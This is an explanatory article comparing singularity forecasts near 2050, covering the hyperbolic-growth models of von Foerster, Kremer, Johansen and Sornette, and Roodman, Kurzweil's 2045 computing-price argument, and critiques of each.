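# Singularity dates near 2050: the models of Kurzweil, Johansen and Sornette, and Roodman

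## Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date

Three quantitative models put a break in human history near the middle of the twenty-first century, but they forecast different events. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, extrapolates the falling price of computation and expects a period of extremely fast technological change around 2045. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted accelerating curves to world population, world output and stock-market indices, and dated an abrupt change of regime to 2052, give or take ten years. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the economist David Roodman modelled inflation-adjusted gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In his fitted model,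 GWP becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047.

Writers use the word "singularity" for all three models, but in two different senses. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula gives an infinite value, as 1/x does at x = 0. The formulas of Johansen and Sornette and of Roodman have a singularity at a date called the critical time, written t_c. Kurzweil's singularity is a period of very fast technological change, and his curves remain finite in 2045 and afterwards. Newspapers often use the word in a still narrower sense. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) uses it both for a curve that climbs to infinity and for the point beyond which machines improve themselves.

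Nobody in this literature expects the number of people or the quantity of goods to become infinite. Johansen and Sornette treat the mathematical singularity as an idealisation that marks an approaching change of regime, much as singularities do in the equations for a phase transition. Roodman suggests reading the infinity in his model as a direction: output may rise enormously, or the system that produces it may collapse.

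### Exponential, double exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time never changes. In double exponential growth, the percentage rate rises exponentially. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as a power of the quantity that is growing.

Suppose three quantities start at 100 and initially grow by 2% a year, compounded continuously. The first keeps growing at 2% forever. The second's growth rate doubles every 20 years, to 4%, then 8%, and so on. The third's growth rate is proportional to its size, so it grows at 4% a year when it reaches 200 and at 8% when it reaches 400.

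| Years elapsed | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 165 | 222 | 200 |
| 40 | 223 | 565 | 500 |
| 45 | 246 | 874 | 1,000 |
| 49 | 266 | 1,315 | 5,000 |
| 50 | 272 | 1,469 | infinite |
| 100 | 739 | 5.9 billion | no value |

The double exponential is above the hyperbola for the first forty years. After a century it is growing at 64% a year, but its value is finite at every date, while the hyperbola has no finite value after year 50. Someone with only the first forty years of data, including the errors usual in historical figures, would struggle to tell the curves apart.

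### The years-left rule

The equation for hyperbolic growth is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where y is the size of the system, t is time and s is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, g = s·y^B. The exponent B is the scale elasticity: a system that is 1% larger grows B% faster. With B = 0 the growth rate is just s and growth is exponential. With any B above zero, however small, the solution reaches infinity at a finite date.

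To see why, gather the y terms on one side:

y^−(1+B) dy = s dt

Integrating from the starting size y₀ at time zero gives

y^−B = y₀^−B − s·B·t

The right-hand side falls steadily as time passes and reaches zero at t_c = y₀^−B/(s·B). When y^−B is zero, y is infinite. Written in terms of the time remaining, the solution is

y = [s·B·(t_c − t)]^(−1/B)

Putting this back into g = s·y^B removes both s and y, and leaves g = 1/[B·(t_c − t)]. Turned round, that is

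years left to the critical time = 1/(B × current growth rate)

In the table, the growth rate starts at 2% and B is 1, so the time left is 1/(1 × 0.02), or 50 years. Halving either the growth rate or B doubles this to 100 years. With B = 0.01 and 2% growth, the infinity still occurs, but after 5,000 years.

Under this rule, any forecast of this type depends on the current growth rate and on B. The growth rate comes from current statistics, but B has to be estimated from history because it describes how growth has responded to size over many doublings. Once B is fixed, the calculation needs no other historical data.

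Infinitely many doublings can fit into 50 years. With B = 1, each doubling takes half the remaining time: 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, for a total of 50. With a larger B, each doubling takes a larger share of the remaining time. Exponential growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date, because every doubling takes as long as the one before.

### Why the plots show straight lines

Taking logarithms of the solution gives

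log y = −(1/B)·log(t_c − t) + constant

This equation gives a straight line on a graph of the logarithm of size against the logarithm of the years left before t_c. The line's slope is −1/B, the exponent that Johansen and Sornette call z. With B = 1, size grows tenfold as the time left falls from 1,000 years to 100, and tenfold again as it falls from 100 years to 10. Exponential growth curves on these axes and would be straight only if the time axis had an ordinary scale.

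Roodman plots gross world product (GWP) against the years left until 2050, both on logarithmic scales. A straight line fits well enough that the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it. The line keeps rising to the right but never reaches 2050, because zero years left is infinitely far along a logarithmic axis.

Such a plot is persuasive partly because of its axes. The range of sizes is so wide that an error of a factor of two in an ancient estimate hardly shows. The analyst also has to choose t_c before drawing the plot. Moving t_c by 20 years changes the time between t_c and a point 2,000 years back by about 1%, but it can double or halve that time for a point from the last few decades. The long early record therefore helps determine the slope but does very little to fix the date, which depends on the most recent observations. Johansen and Sornette plotted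 world population with t_c set at 2030, 2040 and 2050, and found that the later dates fitted the recent data better and the early data worse.

### The doomsday equation of 1960

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in *Science* in November 1960, gave the first well-known date calculated from a hyperbola. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, wrote it with two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot.

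Von Foerster and his students began with the difference between birth and death rates. If that difference is constant, population grows exponentially. Roodman notes that exponential growth requires no interaction between individuals, since two separate groups that each grow at 2% a year also grow at 2% when counted together. Biologists usually let the difference shrink as a population fills its environment, which gives the S-shaped logistic curve of fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his students proposed that humans, by contrast, might deal better with their environment and grow faster as their population increases, because people communicate and form coalitions.

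To test this they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a hyperbola by least squares:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the calendar year. The exponent 0.99 is 1/B, so B is about 1.01, and the growth rate was very nearly proportional to population. The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7%. For a record of two thousand years that includes the Black Death this is a close fit, though much of the early record is itself guesswork.

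The day of the week was a joke, since the critical time had a stated uncertainty of 5.5 years either way. 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today* (2026) points out. Roodman suspects that the three authors first chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted the other constants around it, an approach that would have been much easier with a slide rule.

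They needed the long record because a temporary change in growth can greatly shift the date given by the years-left rule. United Nations estimates in StatisticsTimes' *World population* put growth at 2.07% in 1957 and 1.58% in 1960. With B at 1.01, these rates give critical times of about 2005 and 2023. Most of the fall in growth came from the famine in China that began in 1959, so a temporary disaster moves the date by almost two decades.

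The formula also fails when extended far enough into the past. It gives a plausible 200,000 people a million years ago, but puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The three authors noted this with some amusement.

The table compares the formula's mid-year values with actual population. The 1960 figure is the World Bank's, from FRED's *Population, Total for World* (2026), and the 2000 figure is from GeoRank, a statistics site that uses United Nations data. The 2020 figure is the United Nations estimate in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026).

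| Year | Formula | Actual population | Formula divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.02 billion | 0.93 |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.16 billion | 1.14 |
| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.89 billion | 3.6 |

For about thirty years the real population was ahead of the formula. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it ahead even in 1994, halfway to the date. According to the historian Alan MacEachern, as reported in Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026), the population fell behind the formula in about 1993, and the formula's predictions had been more accurate than those of most demographers in the 1970s and 1980s.

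It had done so even though its central assumption had already failed. Hyperbolic growth requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising, but the rate for world population peaked in 1963, according to *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026). The gap between population and the curve took three decades to show because population started slightly above the curve and the curve was not yet steep. A hyperbolic forecast can therefore look accurate long after the process behind it has changed.

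The date passed on 13 November 2026. The United Nations' 2024 projections, which it still lists as current, put world population at 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026, with growth of 0.83% a year. That implies about 8.33 billion on 13 November.

It is hard to tell whether von Foerster meant the forecast seriously. It was conditional from the start, since the paper said population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two millennia. When some readers wrote to *Science* that the result was absurd, he defended it and did not say it was a joke. MacEachern, who used von Foerster's archive, describes him in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* as a former stage magician and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. On that reading, the forecast was an argument for deliberate population control. Von Foerster's paper did propose a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold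 population steady by reducing the average family to a little over two children.

### Kremer's mechanism: more people, more ideas

Von Foerster's idea of coalitions suggested why growth might rise with population size, but it contained little economics. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a more definite mechanism, in which more people produce more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. In *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development*, Andrey Korotayev sets out the two assumptions from which the hyperbola follows.

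One assumption, from the English economist Thomas Malthus, is that population rises to the limit that technology can support and income per person stays near subsistence. If technology A is measured by the number of people it can feed, then population N grows at the same percentage rate as A.

The other assumption concerns invention. In Kremer's words, "High population spurs technological change because it increases the number of potential inventors". A new idea is useful to everybody, however many people share it, so what matters is the total number of inventors. If each person has the same chance of a useful idea, and each idea improves technology by a given percentage, the growth rate of A is c·N, for some constant c. Since N grows at the same rate as A,

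(dN/dt)/N = c·N, and therefore dN/dt = c·N²

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1.

Korotayev considers a population that grows from 10 million to 100 million. Its technology must now feed ten times as many people, so there is ten times as much technology to improve, and there are ten times as many potential inventors to improve it. Technology and population therefore both grow a hundred times faster in absolute terms, or ten times faster in percentage terms.

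It is doubtful that world population formed one pool of inventors, because in the year 1000 nobody in Tasmania or Hawaii could use an invention from China. Korotayev accepts this for the outlying peoples but replies that most people lived in a connected belt across Eurasia and North Africa, where crops, the plough and ironworking spread from one society to the next. The spread took centuries in antiquity, which may be quick enough for a curve measured over millennia.

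According to Roodman, Kremer estimated B from population figures going back a million years. He calculated the average annual growth rate between each figure and the next, then tested how strongly that rate depended on the population at the time. With data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. The theoretical value of 1 is about two standard errors lower, so the data support a growth rate that rises with population much more firmly than they support strict proportionality. At a current growth rate of 2%, the model reaches infinity in 50 years if B is 1 and in 41 years if B is 1.22.

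Roodman regards Kremer's statistics as the first serious ones in this literature, but he faults the method for attaching a separate random error to each interval between estimates. In an accelerating system, a shock in one interval also affects later ones. A plague that kills a tenth of the population, for example, also slows the growth that follows. The standard error of 0.112 comes from a model that omits this effect.

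The same mechanism implies that total output grows roughly as the square of population, if technology gradually raises income above subsistence and the surplus per person grows in proportion to population. Korotayev fitted a squared hyperbola, with B = 0.5, to estimates of world output from the year 1 to 1973, and it explained 99.86% of the variation. The curve reaches infinity on 23 July 2005, about thirty years after the data end. Output did not explode by that date, so a nearly perfect fit to two thousand years of data did not guarantee an accurate forecast.

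Whether growth reaches infinity depends on a subtle choice in the equations. Kremer adapted his model from one that Ronald Lee published in 1988, which has the same loop between population and technology. Growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology in Lee's version, and on powers of them in Kremer's. A logarithm rises more slowly than a power, so, as Roodman points out, Lee's equations produce double exponentials, which can accelerate without limit but never reach a mathematical singularity.

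## Kurzweil: 2045 from the falling price of computation

Kurzweil bases his date for the singularity on one data series (the amount of computation that $1,000 buys) and on a judgement about how much computation it would take to transform human life. His singularity does not involve any quantity becoming infinite. He set out his reasoning for the date in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), derived 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

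### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a claim about evolutionary processes, in which he includes both biology and technology. The products of each stage serve as tools for making the next, so each stage arrives sooner. For example, engineers design new chips on computers built with the previous generation of chips. People also invest more in the process as its results get better and cheaper. Kurzweil expects the feedback from tools to produce exponential growth, and the extra investment to make the growth rate itself rise exponentially.

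No single method of computing sustains this growth for long. Kurzweil calls each method a paradigm and expects it to follow an S-curve, with progress that starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off as the method exhausts its potential. Growth continues because a new paradigm takes over. The end of one technology therefore counts against the law only if no successor arrives, which makes the law hard to refute at any given moment.

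Kurzweil estimates that the overall pace of technical progress doubles about every ten years. At a constant doubling time, the twenty-first century would contain about 15,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He gives a figure of 20,000 and also expects the doubling time to shorten. Technical progress in general has no unit, and his main evidence that it is accelerating is a chart of historical milestones. He bases the 2045 date on the price-performance of computing, which can be measured as the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys.

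### Knowledge, computing power and money

The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), turns the feedback into equations. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and the constants c₁, c₂ and so on are positive. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

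V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil's data rose faster than that, so he added the resources that people devote to computation, N, and let them grow at a steady rate of their own:

N = c₃·e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t)·W

The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially. The solution is a double exponential:

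W = W₀·exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄t)]

A double exponential is finite at every date. The formula Kurzweil printed in 2001 was not quite a double exponential, because its two exponents multiply to give t², so the growth rate rises linearly rather than exponentially. The 2005 version corrects this.

All the acceleration in the model comes from spending, N, which rises at an assumed rate regardless of what happens to knowledge. If spending instead rose in proportion to knowledge, dW/dt would be proportional to W², which is the hyperbolic equation of Kremer's population model.

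Kurzweil's appendix includes several variants in which knowledge (W) does become infinite. One is the general hyperbolic equation, dW/dt = W^a, in which a is 1 plus the scale elasticity. With dW/dt = C^W, where C is above 1, knowledge starting from zero becomes infinite at t = 1/ln C. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a similar result in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed (V), so that V = e^W. If a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially. If computers do the work, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to e^W, and speed becomes infinite at a finite time. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec used the hyperbolic equation and wrote that he was surprised that raising the exponent from 1 to 2 was enough to produce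 a mathematical singularity.

Kurzweil rejected these variants because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because he thought the data matched a double exponential. He preferred to add a W·ln W term, arguing that a network of n users is worth about n·log n. The equation dW/dt = W + W·ln W gives exp(e^t − 1) if W starts at 1. (The appendix prints exp(e^t), which solves dW/dt = W·ln W instead.) The logarithm keeps growth finite, as it does in Lee's model of population and technology.

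Kurzweil got the 2045 date by extrapolating a curve fitted to data. These equations serve only to explain the curve's shape, and they do not explain it well. By his own figures, semiconductor industry revenue grew by 18% a year from 1958 to 2002, a rise of more than a thousandfold. If revenue is a fair measure of N, the growth rate of computing power should have risen more than a thousandfold too, but on his chart it roughly doubled. Even after correcting for inflation, revenue rose over two hundredfold, so extra money seems to have accelerated computing far less than the model implies.

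### Forty-nine machines

The chart plots speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, for 49 well-known calculators and computers on a logarithmic scale. The earliest are electromechanical machines like those the United States used for its 1890 and 1900 censuses. Next come relay machines, including one for wartime code-breaking, and then vacuum-tube computers, such as the one CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election. Computers with separate transistors follow, and the last group has integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, applies only to this last group.

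Exponential growth would give a straight line on such a chart, and Kurzweil found that the points curved upwards. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. Moravec drew a similar chart from a different but overlapping set of machines, and it also steepens with time. Kurzweil's fitted curve is

S = 10^[6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00]

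where S is the number of calculations per second for $1,000. The values below follow from the formula.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2037 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 9 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

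The century of growth is real, and far too large to be explained by the choice of machines. It is less certain that the growth sped up, partly because famous machines are not a random sample. The figures from 2000 onwards also assume that computers would increasingly do the simple calculations of neural networks, which Kurzweil took to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. This assumption adds the equivalent of about six years of growth.

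In 2004, Kurzweil used a $2,000 personal computer that ran about 2 billion instructions per second, or 10⁹ for each $1,000. The formula gives 2.7 × 10¹⁰ for that year, 27 times as many.

### The capacity of a brain

To relate computation to human intelligence, Kurzweil needed a figure for the computing capacity of a human brain. He used three estimates of the capacity needed for functional simulation, which reproduces what a region of the brain does without copying every cell.

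One figure for the brain's computing power comes from Moravec's work on the retina, which detects edges and motion about ten million times a second. From his experience with robot vision, Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second in all. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the part of the retina that does this processing, so scaling by weight gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

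The engineer Lloyd Watts, who built software models of human hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10¹¹ calculations per second. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, and scaling up to the whole brain again gives about 10¹⁴. The remaining estimate uses a University of Texas simulation of part of the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. The simulation needed about 10⁸ calculations per second for 10,000 neurons, which comes to 10¹⁵ for the brain's 10¹¹ neurons.

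Kurzweil raised these figures to 10¹⁶ as a margin of safety. He estimated that copying a particular person's mind would require 10¹⁹, since it might mean simulating the connections between neurons in detail. For all of humanity, he multiplied 10¹⁶ by ten billion people to get 10²⁶.

Kurzweil takes the rough agreement of the estimates as support for the method, but all of them start from sensing or movement, which researchers understood best, and none measures what reasoning or planning requires. They also assume that computation is spread evenly by weight or by number of neurons. Kurzweil replies that precision hardly matters because a true figure a thousand times higher would delay the singularity by only about eight years. That holds if price-performance keeps growing as fast as he expects.

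### Deriving 2045

Kurzweil compared the early 2030s with the mid-2040s. The capacity added in the mid-2040s, in the third row, follows from his other figures.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ | 10²⁶ |
| World spending on computation in a year | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Calculations per second added in that year | 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | 1 to 1,000 times | 1 billion times |

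Kurzweil projects that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, or 10²⁰ with specialised chips and the use of idle computers on the Internet. At the lower figure, annual spending of $1 trillion would add 10²⁶ calculations per second, about the capacity of all human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy that much, and the machines built in one year would have a billion times the capacity of humanity. Kurzweil sets the singularity at 2045 for that reason.

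The arithmetic is right, but some of the inputs conflict. Going from 10¹⁷ in 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045 would require a doubling every five months, much faster than the fitted curve. Starting from 10²⁰ would require a doubling every eight months, which is close to the curve's rate. The mid-2040s figure therefore seems to include the specialised chips and borrowed computers. Without them, $1,000 does not buy 10²⁶ calculations per second until 2049 in Kurzweil's appendix, and the formula gives about a fortieth of that in 2045. With a thousandfold increase from them, the formula reaches 10²⁶ in about 2042. The book's spending figures also conflict, at a little over $100 billion a year in the main text and already about $1 trillion in the appendix.

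The choice of a billion is harder to defend. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument by the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, points out that Kurzweil never explains why machines would cause a profound disruption at a billion times human capacity and not when they equal it, which he expects in the early 2030s. He writes only that equality would not yet be a profound expansion of intelligence. On this reading, the billion works better as an upper limit, with something disruptive expected to have happened by the time machines reach it.

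AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares the hardware built in a single year with the whole stock of human brains. If production doubles every year, all the computers ever built have about twice the capacity of the latest year's output, so counting them all would bring the date forward by only about a year.

### Human-level AI in 2029

Kurzweil also forecasts that AI will reach human level by 2029, a date easily confused with 2045. In an interview he wrote with himself, *A singularity q + a* (2005), he calls human-level AI "just the precursor". The singularity would come when such machines had redesigned themselves in ever shorter cycles until unenhanced people could no longer follow technical progress. This test differs from the billionfold one, and he offers no calculation that leads from it to 2045.

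Kurzweil's test for 2029 is the Turing test, in which a judge who converses by text has to tell a machine from a person. AI Impacts notes that he has a bet on the outcome. The 2029 date depends on his expectation that hardware with the computing power of one brain would cost $1,000 by around 2020 and that the software would take about a decade longer.

Kurzweil has kept his predictions for 2029 and 2045. *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017) quotes him as predicting that AI will pass a valid Turing test in 2029 and that humans will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines in 2045. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, reporting on his *Guardian* interview, says he still predicts human-level AI by 2029. According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report,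 his 2024 book keeps both dates.

The size of the predicted event has changed, though. In recent interviews, Kurzweil predicts a millionfold increase in the intelligence of people who have merged with AI. His 2005 figure of a billion described the machines built in a single year. On his older figures, multiplying the capacity of ten billion brains by a million would take 10³² calculations per second, a thousandth of what he expected machines to add in 2045.

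### From hardware to intelligence

In 2001, Kurzweil called fast hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for machine intelligence. He expected most of the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, which means studying it to work out its methods. In 2005, he thought researchers would have effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he gives 2029 as the year the work will be complete.

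Kurzweil's evidence was that the resolution of brain scanners doubled every year and that models followed soon after the data. His best example is the Texas simulation of the cerebellum, which had more than 10,000 neurons and 300,000 connections. Researchers gave it a standard learning task, in which an animal or person hears a tone together with a puff of air to the eye and, after one or two hundred trials, blinks at the tone alone. After they adjusted various parameters, the simulation learned and unlearned the response much as people and animals do. When they removed parts of it, the results resembled those from rabbits with damage to the cerebellum.

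This is good evidence that scientists can model a region with simple, repetitive wiring, but weak evidence about the rest of the brain or about dates. Kurzweil argues that understanding of the brain is growing exponentially, but AI Impacts notes that he never compares this growth, in years, with the growth of hardware, so the software might come too late. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed that the growth in understanding is exponential. Kurzweil thinks the brain's design is simpler than it looks, because the genome contains far too little information to specify each connection. In the cerebellum, for example, one basic pattern repeats billions of times.

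No complete working model of a human brain exists in 2026. AI advanced instead through neural networks trained on enormous collections of text. Kurzweil had listed this possibility in 2001, when he wrote that computers would learn to read during the 2010s and could then read all the world's literature. The failure of the brain-modelling schedule therefore does not settle the 2029 forecast, but it weakens the hardware estimate, because there is no particular reason to expect a network trained on text to need the same 10¹⁶ calculations per second as a simulated brain.

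The 2045 forecast needs a stronger assumption, that a billion times more computation amounts to a billion times more intelligence. For some tasks, more computation helps very little. If looking ahead one more move doubles a program's work, a computer a billion times faster can look only 30 moves further. Kurzweil mentions other advantages of machines, such as accurate memory and the ability to copy skills between machines in seconds. These are good reasons to expect machines to be useful beyond their raw speed, but AI Impacts is right that some advantages over people do not make a machine better overall.

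The philosopher John Searle raised a different objection, that running a program is not the same as understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a program for answering questions in Chinese. The man gives perfect answers by following the instructions but understands none of the Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand it either. Kurzweil replies that the man is only a small part of the system, and that he himself understands English even though no single neuron in his head does. He adds that a program able to answer any question would have to be about as complex as a brain.

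Kurzweil concedes that the thought experiment leaves open whether such a machine would be conscious. This matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to live on as software, but less to either date, because passing a Turing test depends only on the machine's answers and the 2045 calculation depends only on computing capacity.

### Limits to growth

Many critics doubt that the growth can last. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, argues that exponential growth is unsustainable in practice and that Kurzweil's reasoning, taken literally, soon becomes absurd. He is referring to Kurzweil's claim that the world would make as much progress in the 14 years after 2000 as in the whole twentieth century, and as much again in the next seven. If each step kept taking half as long as the last, as doublings do in hyperbolic growth with B = 1, progress would become infinite in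 2028.

Kurzweil's model does not imply infinite progress in a finite time. If the pace of progress doubles every decade, successive steps, each equal to 20 years of progress at the starting pace, take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The steps get shorter, but not quickly enough for an infinite number to fit into a finite time.

The more practical worry is that exponential growth runs out of resources, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. Kurzweil accepts that computation has physical limits but thinks they are far off. He cites a calculation by the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Kurzweil thinks 10⁴² is possible without generating much heat. Both figures are far above the 10²⁶ that he expects $1,000 to buy in the mid-2040s.

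Energy is a tighter constraint than these figures suggest. In ordinary computers each step erases information, and erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each calculation erased a single bit, the 10³⁵ calculations per second added in 2045 would use nearly 300 trillion watts, about 15 times the world's present energy consumption. Real calculations erase many bits and use far more than the minimum energy for each one.

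Kurzweil's solution is reversible computing, in which a machine keeps its intermediate results and can run its steps backwards. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done this way, with no minimum energy requirement except for correcting errors and reading out answers. Computers now on general sale are not reversible. For the 2045 figures to hold, reversible machines would have to become cheap and common within two decades.

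The economist John Quiggin, in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), a reprint of his 2005 review of the book, calls Moore's law the key to the argument. Kurzweil would answer that Moore's law is only the fifth paradigm and that the trend began before the chip. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional molecular computing, perhaps with carbon nanotubes, to replace it. By 2026 molecular computing had not taken over. Manufacturers stack some components in layers and build specialised processors that do many calculations at once, but the transistors are still silicon. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil as treating the singularity as inevitable under his law of accelerating returns. Computing moved from one technology to the next four times in a century, which is too few to justify that much confidence in a fifth transition.

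Even if computing keeps improving, the rest of the economy may not. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and others argue that industries such as transport become locked in to old technology because so much investment depends on it. Kurzweil replies that the Internet grew exponentially even though it also needs a vast infrastructure. He thinks transport has levelled off partly because video calls and electronic documents replace many journeys. He expected molecular manufacturing to eventually turn energy and transport into information industries, with table-top devices that can make almost any product arriving in the 2020s. No such device is on the market, so Lanier's objection still holds outside computing.

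### What $1,000 buys now

The price of computation has not followed Kurzweil's curve, though some of his hardware forecasts were close. He expected a supercomputer to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2010 or soon after, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011.

Nvidia launched its GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card in January 2025 at $1,999. The card's peak speed is about 105 trillion calculations per second in standard 32-bit arithmetic, or 5 × 10¹³ per second for $1,000. Nvidia also advertises 3,352 trillion per second in a very coarse 4-bit arithmetic that suits neural networks, or 1.7 × 10¹⁵ for $1,000. Kurzweil's formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ for 2025, so the card falls short by a factor of 30 in 4-bit arithmetic and nearly 1,000 in 32-bit. Converting the price into dollars of the year 2000 would almost halve both gaps, while adding the cost of the rest of the computer would widen them.

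The generous count is the fairer comparison, since Kurzweil allowed for cheap neural-network calculations and specialised chips. By that count, $1,000 still buys less than the 10¹⁶ calculations per second he expected by around 2020, but more than the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in the separate brain estimates.

Growth has also been slower than the curve requires. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research institute Epoch compared 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. On Kurzweil's curve, it doubles about every year over that period. In an interview printed by the NZ Herald, Kurzweil showed an updated chart of the computing power that a dollar had bought over 85 years. The reporter describes a diagonal line, which on a logarithmic scale would mean steady exponential growth without the upward bend of the original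 chart. Kurzweil said the chart showed that the singularity was only 20 years away.

Starting from the generous count for 2025, price-performance would have to double every seven months for $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by 2045. If it doubled every year, it would reach that level in about 2061. At the rate Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured, it would take until about 2115.

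## Charts of evolutionary and historical milestones

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil presented evidence for accelerating progress by plotting major events in evolution and human history, from the origin of life to the computer, on a graph with two logarithmic scales. The horizontal scale shows how many years ago each event occurred, and the vertical scale shows the number of years until the next event. The points fall close to a straight line, and the intervals between events get shorter towards the present.

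Kurzweil took the line as a sign that biological evolution and technology form one accelerating process, but he did not use it to calculate his singularity date of 2045. Other writers have fitted curves to similar lists of events and obtained their own dates.

### Twenty-eight milestones

Kurzweil combined fifteen lists of milestones from different sources to answer the charge that he had picked events to suit his argument. The sources included the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", which scales the history of the universe to a single year. The combined points scattered more widely but followed the same line.

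Kurzweil took the lists from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis had collected 302 dates from thirteen lists and grouped them into 28 milestones. The first is the big bang, and the last, which he dates to 1995, combines the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

To measure how much change each milestone brought, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the change is inversely proportional to the interval that follows. He argued that the greatest events should differ little in importance, but he had no separate measure of importance to check this. On these assumptions, the milestone of 1950, which covers the transistor, nuclear energy and the structure of DNA, introduced roughly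 40 million times as much change as the origin of life.

His way of grouping the dates also favours a straight line. He sorted them into time buckets that widen with age, choosing the widths so that each bucket held one cluster. Such buckets tend to space milestones evenly on a logarithmic scale, and they merge events that lie close together. In his list, the gap between each milestone before 1950 and the next is between a third and three quarters of the earlier milestone's age in 2000.

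### Critical times of 2027, 2029 and 2080

Kurzweil called the acceleration exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, points out that the curve is a hyperbola. Following the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, he replaced the time to the next event with its reciprocal, the number of milestones per year, and looked for the critical time that gave the best fit. For 27 of Modis's milestones, he obtained

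milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. The formula gives about one milestone per century around 1829 and one per millennium around the year 29. Each milestone is roughly half as far from 2029 as the one before. The fit accounts for 99.89% of the variation.

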